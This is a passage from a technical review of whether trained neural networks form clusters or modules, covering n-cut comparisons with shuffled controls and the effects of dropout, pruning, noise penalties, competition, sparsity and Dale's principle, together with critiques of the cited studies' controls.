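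Even that isn't enough in a linear network, because the rotation doesn't change the sum. The sum is $a^2 + b^2$ in the unrotated six-neuron network, where $c = a$ and $d = b$, and $c^2 + d^2$ in the rotated one, which also equals $a^2 + b^2$. In the experiments, a linear network trained with $\alpha = 2$ did not separate its channels. A nonlinear activation function can make the sums differ. If the inputs are never negative, the unrotated network works with ReLU neurons without a bias. The rotated one needs a bias to keep $c$ above zero, because $c$ carries the difference between $a$ and $b$, which can be negative. The bias makes $c$ more active on average, which raises the sum.

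Noise slows down learning, and too much makes the network less accurate. Qian and colleagues therefore turned the formula into a penalty that needs no noise, the sum over all layers of $w_{ij}^2 h_i^2$. This penalty produced the same four channels, but an L2 penalty didn't. Networks with activation functions that level off, such as tanh, separated less. Dropout had a similar effect in their experiments, because the error from losing a neuron also grows with the square of its activation.

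Training can't lower this penalty by rescaling ReLU neurons, because rescaling leaves $w_{ij}^2 h_i^2$ unchanged. The penalty therefore doesn't need the normalization that Filan and colleagues used, an advantage that Qian and colleagues don't discuss.

In another experiment, the task mixed the second and third inputs before applying the functions. The first layer of the trained network had three groups, one of which did the mixing, and the later layers had four. When the task instead mixed two of the results at the end, the network kept four groups until the last layer. The penalty thus confined the mixing to the layer where the task required it, even when the inputs were not already separated in the right way.

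These results are stronger evidence about function than those for the earlier penalties, because if the only path to output 1 starts from input 1, the neurons on that path can't be computing output 2. The separated networks also made smaller errors than L2-penalized ones when Qian and colleagues added noise during testing, as long as training had included enough examples. But the number of examples needed to produce separate channels grew exponentially with the number of independent functions. The task is also an ideal case, because its functions share nothing, while a task like recognizing photographs may not divide into such independent parts.

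### Competition between groups of neurons

Rossigneux and Haroun, in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), leave the weights unconstrained and make groups of neurons compete for images. They split a layer of 512 neurons into four modules. For each image, only the module with the strongest total activity passes on its output, and the other modules' outputs are set to zero.

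Two additions to the loss shape the competition. Let $q_k$ be a module's share in the competition for an image, computed from the activities of all the modules so that the shares add up to 1. The first addition is the entropy

$$H(q) = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k$$

averaged over images. It is low when one module clearly wins. The second is minus the entropy of the average shares across a batch of images, which is low when every module wins about equally often. Without it, one module could take over, because a module that wins more images also receives more training. Neither term uses the images' labels. In most experiments, the modules could also grow or shrink at each other's expense.

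The main measure of specialization is the mutual information between an image's class and the winning module. It is 0 if the class says nothing about which module wins, and cannot exceed $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, with four modules. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes:

| Training | Accuracy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.036 |
| Penalty of Golechha and colleagues | 57.7% | 0.049 |
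| Competition | 57.8% | 0.649 |

In the competitive network, classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance. With more modules, the categories became finer. The training itself explains part of the contrast in the table, because the two entropy terms reward clear and balanced choices of module and the other networks had no such reward. But those terms do not require the choices to follow classes.

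Removing modules gives weaker evidence that they do separate jobs. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the module that was most often the most active for it, then removed one module at a time. The gap below is the drop in accuracy on the removed module's own classes minus the drop on the other classes, in percentage points.

| Training | Gap in second hidden layer | Gap in third hidden layer |
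|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.6 | 6.8 |
| Penalty of Golechha and colleagues | 21.9 | 13.9 |
| Competition | 11.0 | 18.2 |

In the second hidden layer, competition raised the mutual information about 18-fold but left the gap almost the same as in an ordinary network. In the third, it made a real difference to the gap. Rossigneux and Haroun describe the penalty of Golechha and colleagues as failing to produce specialization, yet it gave the largest gap in the second layer. Rossigneux and Haroun point out that the penalty spread classes very unevenly across modules, using the equivalent of only 2.5 modules in that layer and 1.7 in the next. That is a fair reason to prefer competition, but the lesion results don't support the claim that penalized clusters have no roles.

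A further experiment kept all four modules active during training while still rewarding competition. Each module came to respond most strongly to certain classes but worked poorly alone, because it had learned to rely on the others. A selective response to a class therefore doesn't mean that a module can handle that class alone. Only networks that had to work with a single active module during training could do so reliably afterwards. Rossigneux and Haroun didn't test whether their modules also form clusters in the weight graph, and in most of their experiments only one layer had modules.

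### Separating excitation from inhibition

All the structural measures so far ignore signs. Most neurons in the brain either excite every neuron they connect to or inhibit every one, a rule known as Dale's principle. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, impose this rule on recurrent networks. They write the matrix of recurrent weights as

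$$W = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_0)\,D$$

The first factor contains no negative numbers. The second is a diagonal matrix with one entry per neuron. Each entry settles at 1 for an excitatory neuron and −1 for an inhibitory one. Training can change a neuron's type here, whereas earlier networks of this kind fixed it at the start and often performed worse than unconstrained networks.

Measuring clusters in such a network calls for a score that treats the two signs differently. Signed modularity is high when positive connections fall mainly within groups and negative ones mainly between them. A common definition is

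$$Q_{\text{signed}} = \frac{w^+ Q^+ - w^- Q^-}{w^+ + w^-}$$

where $w^+$ and $w^-$ are the total sizes of the positive and negative weights, and $Q^+$ and $Q^-$ are the modularity scores of each kind taken alone.

Scores that use the signs of weights can detect structure that scores based on absolute weights miss. In the greenhouse controller with separate neurons for lamps and blinds, no two-way division that separated those neurons scored above about 0.05 on ordinary modularity. The signed score is 0.27 for a division with the lamp neuron, its output and the west sensors in one group, and the blind neuron, its output and the east sensors in the other. In this division, all five negative connections, which run from the west sensors to the blind neuron, are between the groups. The division separates the two hidden neurons, but it assigns each sensor to only one job, although both jobs use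 all ten sensors.

Wang and colleagues trained their networks on 20 short cognitive tasks and divided the neurons with two kinds of spectral clustering, one of which accounts for the direction of connections. Their networks matched the accuracy of unconstrained networks and had higher signed modularity than both those networks and earlier designs that follow Dale's principle. The higher modularity may partly reflect sparsity, because the ReLU in the formula sets about half of the recurrent weights to zero before training, and sparse networks are easier to divide. Comparing each network with shuffled copies that keep the zeros and each neuron's type would help show how much of the modularity comes from sparsity.

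They also examined function by grouping neurons by their responses instead of their connections. The network had to choose the stronger of two noisy signals, and each neuron was grouped by which signal it responded to more strongly. Neurons in the same group mostly excited each other and mostly inhibited those in the other group. Neuroscientists have long used this arrangement to model decisions, because each group strengthens itself and suppresses the other. The unconstrained network could also do the task, but it didn't have this pattern.

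Wang and colleagues trained networks on four tasks in turn, for ten rounds. Networks with their design forgot earlier tasks less than unconstrained networks did, and tasks with opposite rules interfered less with each other during training. Both results would make sense if different neurons handled different rules, but the more stable training they found in these networks could also contribute. Removing one group of neurons and testing the network on all four tasks would distinguish the two explanations more directly.

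## Are trained networks more clusterable than fair controls?

In 2021, Filan and colleagues ran the broadest set of tests of whether ordinary training produces clear clusters. They trained five networks for each combination of dataset and training method, and also tested large networks already trained on ImageNet. They divided each network into 12 clusters and compared its n-cut with those of 50 shuffled copies, or 100 for the ImageNet networks.

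Trained networks often scored lower than their shuffled copies, by margins that ranged from tiny to substantial. For several kinds of network, the trained versions scored higher.

### How large the gap is

Dividing an n-cut by 12 gives roughly the share of edge weight that leaves its cluster. The last row of the table shows one of the failures.

| Network | N-cut | N-cut of shuffles | Share leaving | Share leaving in shuffles |
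|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP on MNIST, no regularization | 10.02 | 10.17 | 83.5% | 84.8% |
| MLP on MNIST, dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 69.6% | 77.1% |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 7.80 | 8.21 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 4.13 | 4.19 | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Inception-V3 on ImageNet | 2.91 | 2.94 | 24.3% | 24.5% |
| MLP with L1 penalty and pruning | 10.06 | 2.72 | 83.8% | 22.7% |

Untrained MLPs start at 10.2 to 10.4, which means about 86% of edge weight leaves its cluster. Training without regularization hardly changes this. With dropout and pruning, the share falls by about 16 percentage points. Shuffled copies, which have the same mix of large, small and missing weights, account for about nine of those points. The remaining seven or so depend on where training put the weights, so this part of the drop could reflect how work is organized within the network.

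A network can pass a significance test while being only slightly more clusterable than its controls. According to *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, pruned networks are often more modular than about 99.7% of random networks with the same weights. That figure means only that they were more modular than all 320 shuffled networks they were compared with. Seven of the ten MNIST networks trained without dropout passed this test. Their average n-cut, with four clusters, was 2.00, against 2.04 for the shuffled networks, a difference of one percentage point in the share of weight leaving a cluster.

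The two deepest networks in the table, ResNet-50 and Inception-V3, have the lowest n-cuts and also the smallest gaps. Depth is probably the main reason their n-cuts are so low. If a plain chain of layers is joined by 48 sets of connections, all with the same total weight, cutting it by depth into 12 bands gives an n-cut of about 2.75, however the weights are arranged within each set. Real ImageNet networks have branches and skip connections, so this figure is only a guide, but shuffling weights within layers can't remove clusters that come from depth. VGG-16 has far fewer layers, so the arrangement of its weights makes more difference.

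In *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Casper, Hod and colleagues describe image networks up to ImageNet scale as "often highly clusterable". ResNet-50's absolute score fits that description, but a ResNet-50 with its weights shuffled is almost as clusterable.

Golechha and colleagues compared single layers only with a random assignment of neurons to clusters. A clustering algorithm can usually do somewhat better than random assignment even in a shuffled layer, so their ten-point gap on CIFAR-10 would probably be smaller against shuffled copies. They also tried grouping weights that training tended to update together, which raised the score slightly but left it close to chance.

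### Networks that lose to their shuffles

The L1-regularized MLPs have the most extreme result in the 2021 paper. Their n-cut of 10.06 is close to that of an untrained network, while their shuffled copies average 2.72. Taken at face value, this result means that training left the weights far less clusterable than a random arrangement of the same weights.

The shuffled copies more likely score well because shuffling leaves some pairs of neurons nearly disconnected from the rest of the network. An L1 penalty leaves a few large weights among many that are close to zero. Shuffling scatters the large ones, and some end up joining two neurons that have no other strong connections. Suppose an edge of size 0.9 joins such a pair, and each neuron's remaining edges add up to 0.1. The pair has a volume of 2 and only 0.2 of it leaves, so as a cluster it adds 0.1 to the n-cut. Eleven pairs like this, with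 every other neuron in a twelfth cluster, would give a total of about 1.1, which is an excellent score even though nearly the whole network is still in one cluster.

Dividing by volume guards against splitting off a single neuron, but not against splitting off a pair with one strong edge. Pruning alone shouldn't create many of these pairs, since removing 90% of the weights between two layers of 256 neurons still leaves each neuron with about 26 connections to the next layer. For such a pair to form, the remaining weights also have to be very unequal. In a trained network, large weights are useful only if they form paths from the input to the output, which makes isolated pairs less likely.

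The L2-regularized MLPs that Filan and colleagues retrained because of their near-zero n-cuts had the same problem. A fair comparison would exclude such cases from both the trained networks and the shuffles, but the L1 shuffles stayed in despite their very low average n-cut. Setting a minimum cluster size, or reporting the sizes of the 12 clusters, would help tell real divisions from accidental ones.

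Most of the VGG convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 were far less clusterable than their shuffled copies, although VGG-16 trained on ImageNet was more clusterable than its shuffled copies. None of the pruned small CNNs was more clusterable than its shuffled copies.

The 2020 paper had already reported weak results for MLPs trained on greyscale versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs. Without dropout, only one of ten pruned networks scored below all its shuffles, and five scored above all of them. Before pruning, all ten scored above every shuffle. With four clusters, their n-cuts were about 2.4, much like those of untrained networks, while their shuffles scored about 2.25. Training had therefore made the weights uneven enough that a random rearrangement of them divided better than an untrained network, but the trained arrangement itself did not.

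Isolated pairs are a less convincing explanation here, because the shuffled scores were only moderately lower than the trained ones and varied little from copy to copy. These networks may mix information from across the image more thoroughly than a random arrangement would. They were poor classifiers, with a test accuracy of about 42%, so they are weak evidence about what successful networks do.

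### The result depends on the number of clusters

The main 2021 results use 12 clusters, but results depend on the number chosen. The 2020 paper repeated its tests with 2, 4, 7 and 10 clusters. The table shows how many of ten pruned MLPs, trained without dropout, scored below all their shuffled versions.

| Clusters | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 4 | 7 | 10 | 1 |
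| 7 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 2 |

With two clusters, no MNIST or Fashion-MNIST network passes, with or without dropout. The MNIST networks scored 0.333 on average and their shuffles 0.330. They probably fail because cutting between layers already makes a good two-way division.

On MNIST, the gap grows with the number of clusters, from 1.1 percentage points of edge weight with four clusters to 2.2 with seven and 2.6 with ten. This fits the idea that a finer division has to use structure within the layers as well as their order.

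CIFAR-10 without dropout shows the opposite pattern. Nine of ten networks pass at two clusters, though by a very small margin (0.306 against 0.313), and hardly any pass at four or more. The paper conjectures that its results hold for any number of clusters that isn't too small. That is reasonable for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and for CIFAR-10 with dropout, where at least nine of ten networks passed at every setting. It doesn't hold for CIFAR-10 without dropout, where most networks fail with more than two clusters.

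### Shuffles that keep the zeros in place

Pruning removes some connections, and the pattern of those that remain may be enough to create the clusters. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* tested this with the stricter shuffles, which leave every zero in place. Each row below averages the paper's individual results for ten pruned networks, each divided into four clusters.

| Training | Trained | Ordinary shuffles | Zeros kept in place | Networks below all ordinary shuffles | Networks below all zero-keeping shuffles |
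|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.00 | 2.04 | 2.07 | 7 | 7 |
| MNIST, dropout | 1.84 | 2.04 | 1.90 | 10 | 9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.88 | 1.99 | 1.94 | 10 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, dropout | 1.73 | 2.01 | 1.79 | 10 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.06 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 1 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 1.84 | 2.00 | 1.87 | 9 | 2 |

In networks trained with dropout, most of the clusterability advantage over ordinary shuffles comes from which weights are zero. Shuffles that keep the zeros in place reproduce about two thirds of the gap on MNIST and three quarters on Fashion-MNIST. The rest comes from the sizes of the nonzero weights.

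In MNIST networks trained without dropout, by contrast, shuffling the weights among the surviving connections leaves the network slightly less clusterable than a fully random arrangement. The trained network is still more clusterable than the random arrangement because of which connections have the large weights.

The paper shows results for representative MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks and concludes that they are more clusterable than expected from their pattern of connections alone. This is true on average for both datasets, but none of the ten Fashion-MNIST networks trained without dropout scored below all its zero-keeping shuffles. The CIFAR-10 networks gave little support for this conclusion, with or without dropout. The test rules out the idea that clusters depend only on which connections survive for most of the MNIST networks, and for most of the Fashion-MNIST networks trained with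 dropout.

The p-values in the appendix tables imply that the number of shuffled copies, out of 320, that do at least as well as the trained network is always a multiple of ten. For example, 0.034 is (10 + 1)/321, and 0.065 is (20 + 1)/321. Independent shuffles would almost never produce this pattern in every table. The code probably counted each of 32 distinct shuffles ten times, in which case the smallest possible p-value is 1/33, or about 0.03, instead of 1/321. This matters for a single network, but much less for the MNIST networks with dropout. Nine out of ten of those beat every zero-keeping shuffle, which would be very unlikely by luck even with 32 shuffles each.

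### What a fairer control would keep

Ordinary shuffling changes each neuron's total weight, which can bias the comparison in either direction. In the six-neuron network where both of $a$'s connections have size 0.9 and both of $b$'s have size 0.1, the best division scores 0.625. The average over all 36 arrangements of the weights is about 0.54, so the network looks less clusterable than its shuffles. If shuffling must instead preserve the total weight each neuron receives and the total it sends, the first layer has only one possible arrangement and the second has two. Both give a score of 0.625, so the network is exactly average against this control.

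Some of the CIFAR-10 failures could have a similar cause, if training concentrated weight on a few neurons and shuffling spread it out again. Keeping the zeros in place during the shuffle solves only part of the problem, because it preserves the number of connections each neuron has but not their total weight.

A control can also preserve too much. In the network with two clean chains, four of the 36 arrangements keep every neuron's totals, and all four consist of two clean chains, so no test against them could detect the clusters. A network with hundreds of thousands of weights can be rearranged in far more ways while keeping these totals, so the stricter control would be informative there.

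Network scientists already have ways to randomize networks while keeping these totals. *Weight-conserving characterization of complex functional brain networks* (2011) introduced random networks that keep each node's number of connections and the full list of weights, and nearly match each node's total weight. *Scale invariance and statistical significance in complex weighted networks* (2025) draws the connections and the weights separately and multiplies them, which keeps the connection counts and the totals on average. *Weighted directed clustering* (2021) used a simpler method on a social network, shuffling weights only among each node's own outgoing connections. In an MLP, this would keep the total weight leaving every pixel, including the little-used ones at the edge of the image, but not the total arriving at each hidden neuron.

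The details of such a control can change the answer. *Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (2026) compared three controls for networks wired like human brains, to estimate how much the placement of the weights affects a network's error. The estimate was 0.005 with a control that ignored each node's total weight and 0.017 with one that matched the totals closely. A third control, which gave the largest weights to connections between the nodes with the largest totals, was also meant to match the totals. It matched them less closely than the second control did, and the estimate with it was 0.067.

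Stricter controls have overturned or explained findings about brain-like wiring. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) compared randomly wired artificial networks with ones wired like a connectome, a map of the connections in a nervous system. The connectome-like networks appeared to have an advantage, but it vanished when each neuron in the random networks had as many connections as in the connectome. This held across five randomly rewired networks, each trained three times.

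*Pre-registered spectral and certified mixing analysis* (2026) is closer to the n-cut, because it looks for groups of neurons that a random walker on the fruit fly's connectome seldom leaves. Its measure is an eigenvalue that approaches 1 when such a group exists. The real connectome scored 0.945. Copies that kept each neuron's outgoing weights but redrew their targets freely scored about 0.15. Copies that also kept the number of connections between each pair of cell types scored almost exactly the same as the real connectome, and the group they contained was nearly the same size.

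The trap is still real, but that result shows that knowing which cell types connect to which is enough to predict it. The Berkeley shuffles similarly preserve some coarse structure, the total weight between each pair of layers, which is why very deep networks are barely more clusterable than their shuffled versions.

A control could also account for position. In a brain, nearby neurons connect more often than distant ones. *Community detection in network neuroscience* (2020) argues that controls which preserve only connection counts are too lenient, because swapping connections at random creates far more long-distance ones than a real brain has, and it describes alternatives that take distance into account. An MLP that takes images as input has a similar bias if its hidden neurons draw on patches of neighbouring pixels. A control for this could slide each neuron's whole pattern of pixel weights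 to a random position in the image, which would keep the patches but break any coordination between them. The convolutional results don't need this control, since each channel covers the whole image and the graph leaves out the pixels.

The arbitrary scale of each ReLU neuron is a separate problem. A control that keeps each neuron's total weight would also keep that scale, so one would have to normalize the weights first. Some measures avoid this problem. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026), for example, divides the strength of each connection by the sizes of the two weight matrices that produce it.

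Replacing the n-cut with the modularity score $Q$ might seem to solve part of the problem, since $Q$ compares each edge with what the two nodes' total weights would predict. The standard formula expects the weight between nodes $i$ and $j$ to be

$$\frac{k_i k_j}{2m}$$

where $k_i$ and $k_j$ are the nodes' total weights and $m$ is the total weight of all edges. It therefore expects connections between neurons in the same layer, where none can exist. A version for layered networks would multiply the weight that $i$ sends forward by the weight that $j$ receives, then divide by the total between their two layers, and it would expect nothing anywhere else.

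Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, looked for groups of neurons in small networks trained to navigate grid worlds. A standard algorithm for maximizing $Q$ produced groups that covered too few layers, partly because each input connects to so many neurons. They got better results by leaving the inputs out at first, then merging neighbouring groups when merging improved both their separation and their match with groups of neurons that were active together.

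The objection about layers doesn't apply to *Clustering units in neural networks*, which computes $Q$ from similarities between neurons in the same layer. Dropout greatly increased modularity, while other kinds of regularization had smaller effects. This agrees with the large dropout effect in the Berkeley results, which used a different graph and baseline. But the finding is about neurons that behave alike, so it can't show whether the weight graph would pass a stricter test.

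No published study appears to have repeated the n-cut comparisons on trained image classifiers using controls that keep each neuron's total weight, so the gap of about seven percentage points for MLPs with dropout and pruning could partly reflect how unevenly training distributes weight among neurons.

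## What makes a network clusterable?

During training, an optimizer updates a network's weights thousands of times, the network learns a task, and pruning or dropout may change it further. Filan and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these changes on clusterability by varying the data and the training method. Their n-cuts below are for 12 clusters, and the "gap" is how far a network's average n-cut lies below that of its shuffled copies.

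### Updates without learning

If weight updates alone produced clusters, they would do so on any data. To test this, Filan and colleagues generated 60,000 images in which every pixel was an independent random number, and gave each image a random label from 0 to 9. They trained ten MLPs on these images with dropout and ten without. The networks learned nothing, and their accuracy stayed at about 10% even on the training images.

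Before pruning, the networks without dropout had an average n-cut of 10.29, within the range for untrained networks. Pruning lowered it to 9.34, but the shuffled copies averaged 9.33. None of the 20 networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled copies. Pruning reduced the share of edge weight leaving a cluster by about eight percentage points, and having fewer weights accounts for all of that drop.

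The results hardly changed when the unpruned phase lasted 1,000 epochs instead of 20. The average n-cut was 10.27 before pruning and 9.33 after it, the same as for the shuffles. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* had used four clusters and called its result somewhat ambiguous, because after 1,000 epochs one of the ten networks without dropout and three of the ten with it scored below all their shuffles. With 12 clusters, no network scored below all its shuffles.

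This is good evidence that updates alone don't create clusters. The control is imperfect, because updates on unlearnable labels may largely cancel out, leaving the weights closer to where they started than ordinary training would.

### Memorizing noise

Filan and colleagues then reduced the number of random images to 3,000, few enough for the networks to memorize. They trained the networks for 100 epochs, then for another 100 with pruning, and showed the images in the same order each time. All ten networks without dropout learned every label. Their n-cut averaged 10.09 before pruning, slightly below the range for untrained networks, and 8.75 after it. The shuffled copies averaged 9.15, and each of the ten networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled copies.

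The number of updates can't explain the difference. With 128 images per update, 100 epochs on 3,000 images take about 2,400 updates, while 20 epochs on 60,000 images take about 9,400. The networks that clustered had learned something, even though they had received fewer updates before pruning.

These networks learned a task with no meaningful sub-tasks. The images contain no strokes, sleeves or heels, and the label of one image gives no information about the label of another. Yet the gap of 0.41 is larger than the 0.30 for MNIST networks trained and pruned without dropout. A network can therefore be more clusterable than its shuffled versions by as much as a digit classifier is, even when its clusters have no meaningful sub-tasks to perform. This is some of the strongest evidence against inferring from clusters alone that they do separate jobs.

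The clusters in these networks might still do separate jobs, with different groups of neurons storing the labels of different images, though this division would be arbitrary. Alternatively, learning may line up large weights in successive layers, because a signal reaches the output only along an unbroken path, and shuffling breaks these paths. Removing one cluster at a time and checking which images the network can no longer label correctly would help to distinguish these explanations.

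### Tasks with parallel parts

Even if clusters don't require sub-tasks, a task that divides into sub-tasks might produce more clusters. Filan and colleagues squeezed two MNIST digits side by side into one 28-by-28 image. In the "halves-same" version, both digits belong to the same class, which is the answer. In "halves-diff", the two digits are drawn independently, and the answer is the last digit of their sum. They expected halves-diff to produce clearer clusters, because a network could solve it by reading each side separately and combining the results near the output. They built the same pair of tasks from Fashion-MNIST, using the number assigned to each type of clothing in place of the digit.

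| Task, after pruning | N-cut | N-cut of shuffles | Gap | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, halves-same | 8.92 | 9.04 | 0.11 | 3 of 5 |
| MNIST, halves-diff | 8.46 | 9.18 | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, halves-same | 8.45 | 8.80 | 0.35 | 4 of 5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, halves-diff | 8.64 | 9.05 | 0.41 | 5 of 5 |

The MNIST result fits the prediction well, but the Fashion-MNIST result barely fits it. On Fashion-MNIST, the gap hardly grows, and the n-cut is worse on the task that can be divided into separate parts.

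The two versions also differ in difficulty. Halves-same has only ten pairings of classes and can be solved using only one side, while halves-diff has 100 pairings and requires both. Since memorizing random labels can produce clusters, some of the extra clustering may come from having more to learn. A better control would be an equally hard task that doesn't divide into parts. The training method can also matter as much as the task. On ordinary MNIST, adding dropout widens the gap from 0.30 to 0.90.

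For convolutional networks, the team put the two images in separate input channels, like the colour channels of a photograph, instead of side by side. Convolution followed by pooling makes a channel fairly insensitive to position, so placing the images side by side would separate them poorly. These "stack" tasks moved the results in the expected direction, but only slightly. After pruning, the MNIST networks scored 0.38 above their shuffles on stack-same and 0.21 above them on stack-diff. On Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 0.22 above and 0.04 below. No pruned network beat all its shuffles. The graph of a CNN leaves out the input, where the two images are most clearly separate.

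The largest gap came from a task with no images, in which the network received two random numbers, $x$ and $y$, and had to compute 512 polynomials at once. Each polynomial is the sum of a different subset of the nine products $x^i y^j$ with exponents of 0, 1 or 2, which gives $2^9 = 512$. Filan and colleagues expected the network to compute the products somewhat independently and then add them up. After pruning, the average n-cut was 8.01, compared with 9.30 for the shuffles, so the share of edge weight leaving a cluster was 11 percentage points lower.

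That is consistent with the network having separate parts for separate products, but it doesn't show that it does. There was no matching task in which the outputs shared no products. A network with two inputs and 512 outputs also has a very different graph from an image classifier. And outputs that use many of the same products would tend to connect to the same hidden neurons, whether or not each product had its own part of the network.

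### A prediction that failed

The team first thought that different regions of a network process different types of input. They tested this by mixing MNIST with a dataset they called LINES, made up of images of white vertical lines on a black background, each labelled with the number of lines. If one region handled digits and another handled lines, a network trained on the mixture should have a lower n-cut than networks trained on either dataset alone.

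| Training data | N-cut without dropout | N-cut with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8.88 | 8.35 |
| LINES | 7.36 | 6.85 |
| Mixed, every class contains both kinds of image | 7.96 | 6.93 |
| Mixed, classes 0–4 are lines and 5–9 are digits | 8.26 | 7.78 |

All four mixtures scored between the two original datasets, and those without dropout were close to the midpoint of 8.12. The last row is stronger evidence against the hypothesis, because its two kinds of image don't even share output neurons. If regions specialized by type of input, this case should have been the easiest to divide, but it had a higher n-cut than the other mixture.

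Filan and colleagues warn against generalizing from this result, because LINES is artificial and the dropout networks classified only 30% of its test images correctly. They also compare raw n-cuts here, without using shuffled copies as a baseline, so differences in how uneven the weights are could hide an effect. Studies of function have reported separation in a similar situation. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which convolutional networks that learned both faces and objects developed a subnetwork for each.

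### Pruning widens some gaps and reverses others

Pruning lowers the n-cut of MLPs even when they have learned nothing. Its effect on the gap depends on the network, as the averages below show. A negative gap means the trained networks scored worse than their shuffles.

| Network | Gap before pruning | Gap after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| MLP, MNIST, dropout | 0.33 | 0.90 |
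| MLP, polynomials | 0.38 | 1.29 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, dropout | −0.56 | 1.64 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | −0.01 | −0.43 |
| Small CNN, MNIST, L2 penalty | 2.20 | −0.99 |

In these MLPs, pruning at least doubles an existing gap, probably because many small weights remain after training that contribute little to the answers but together make up much of the edge weight. Removing them makes the learned pattern in the graph easier to see.

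Pruning made small CNNs less clusterable, the opposite of its effect on MLPs. All five CNNs trained with an L2 penalty were far more clusterable than their shuffles before pruning, but none was afterwards. This may be partly because each edge in a CNN's graph stands for nine weights and disappears only if pruning removes all nine. If pruning removed 90% of the weights at random, about 61% of the edges would survive. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the VGG networks also have many such edges, and those trained with dropout became much more clusterable when pruned.

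### Why dropout increases clustering

Dropout increased clustering in both the Berkeley group's experiments and those in *Clustering units in neural networks*. The Berkeley group had expected it to reduce clustering, because a neuron that can't rely on any particular input should spread its weight over many, which ought to blur the boundaries between groups of neurons. *Clustering units in neural networks* made the same prediction before its experiments, for much the same reason.

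The second team offers an explanation based on MLPs it trained at 14 dropout rates from 5% to 70%, grouping the neurons in each hidden layer by function. As the rate rose, the modularity score increased sharply, but the number of clusters hardly changed. The contrast between clusters grew because the neurons within each one became near-copies of each other. The researchers suggest that this may also explain the Berkeley result, and say that such clusters have little to do with modules in the ordinary sense.

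Duplication fits the weight-based results fairly well. Copies of a neuron have similar connections, so pruning should remove mostly the same connections from each copy and leave a visible block. That would explain why so much of dropout networks' advantage over ordinary shuffles comes from which weights are zero.

The noise experiments of Qian and colleagues suggest a different explanation, in which dropout makes it costly to mix unrelated signals. At a rate of $p$, the usual method sets an activation $h$ to zero with probability $p$ and otherwise divides it by $1-p$, which keeps the average at $h$ and gives a variance of

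$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,h^2$$

At the Berkeley rate of 50%, the variance is $h^2$. In experiments by Qian and colleagues, noise with a variance of only $0.01\,h^2$ separated four independent channels, and stronger noise of this type separated them more clearly.

The two explanations have opposite implications for whether clusters do separate jobs. Duplication produces clusters of redundant neurons, while a penalty on mixing produces clusters that handle different signals. Both could happen in the same network. One test would be to merge near-identical neurons and cluster the network again, since clusters due only to duplication should mostly disappear.

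Dropout seems to make a network more clusterable only when the network has something to learn. On unlearnable images, the n-cut with dropout was 9.31 and the shuffles averaged 9.32. When the task was to memorize 3,000 images, dropout held average training accuracy to 21%, and the gap between the n-cut and the shuffles' average was 0.16 instead of 0.41.

### Sparsity across several tasks

Pruning and L1 penalties both make networks sparse. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) tested whether sparsity also leads parts of a network to specialize. They trained MLPs with three hidden layers of 300 neurons to read two seven-bit numbers, $a$ and $b$, and compute five results at once: $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$. Each result had its own block of output neurons, but all five tasks shared the hidden layers.

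To find out which weights matter for which task, they set each weight to zero in turn and measured the change in every output block. The importance of weight $q$ for task $r$ is

$$S_{r,q} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|f_r(x) - f_r^{(-q)}(x)\big\|^2$$

where $f_r(x)$ is the network's output for task $r$ on input $x$, and $f_r^{(-q)}(x)$ is the output without that weight. For each task, they selected roughly the most important quarter of the weights in each weight matrix. They then silenced all the other weights together and tested what the remaining subnetwork could do.

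A second measure shows how specialized the selected weights are. After adjusting for the size of each task's outputs, let $p_r$ be the share of a weight's importance that belongs to task $r$. With five tasks, the weight's specialization is

$$z = \frac{\sum_r p_r^2 - \frac{1}{5}}{1 - \frac{1}{5}}$$

The value $z$ is 0 for a weight that matters equally to all five tasks and 1 for a weight that matters to only one. A layer's score $M$ is the average of $z$ over its weights, with more important weights counting more.

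Shi and colleagues varied the strength and form of the penalty, the family of tasks and the architecture, mostly with 30 networks per condition. Without a penalty, $M$ reached only 0.28 in the deepest of the three hidden blocks of weights. With an L1 penalty, it reached 0.48 at strength 1 and 0.88 at strength 5, but did not rise further at strength 10. The first block stayed comparatively unspecialized. An L2 penalty had a much weaker effect, as did a weak L1 penalty in the earlier layers. Subnetworks selected for one task kept much of their accuracy on it and did worse on the others. The same was true for logical rules, pairs of digit images and a small transformer.

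Sparsity therefore produced specialization in these networks, although the highest values of $M$ should be interpreted cautiously. A weight in the deepest block affects the answers through a single neuron in the last hidden layer. If the output layer is linear, that weight's influence is divided among tasks solely according to which outputs the neuron feeds. An L1 penalty removes some of those output connections, so part of the rise in $M$ follows almost automatically from the penalty. The specialization is real, but it may be confined to the last step before the outputs, which the experimenters had already separated.

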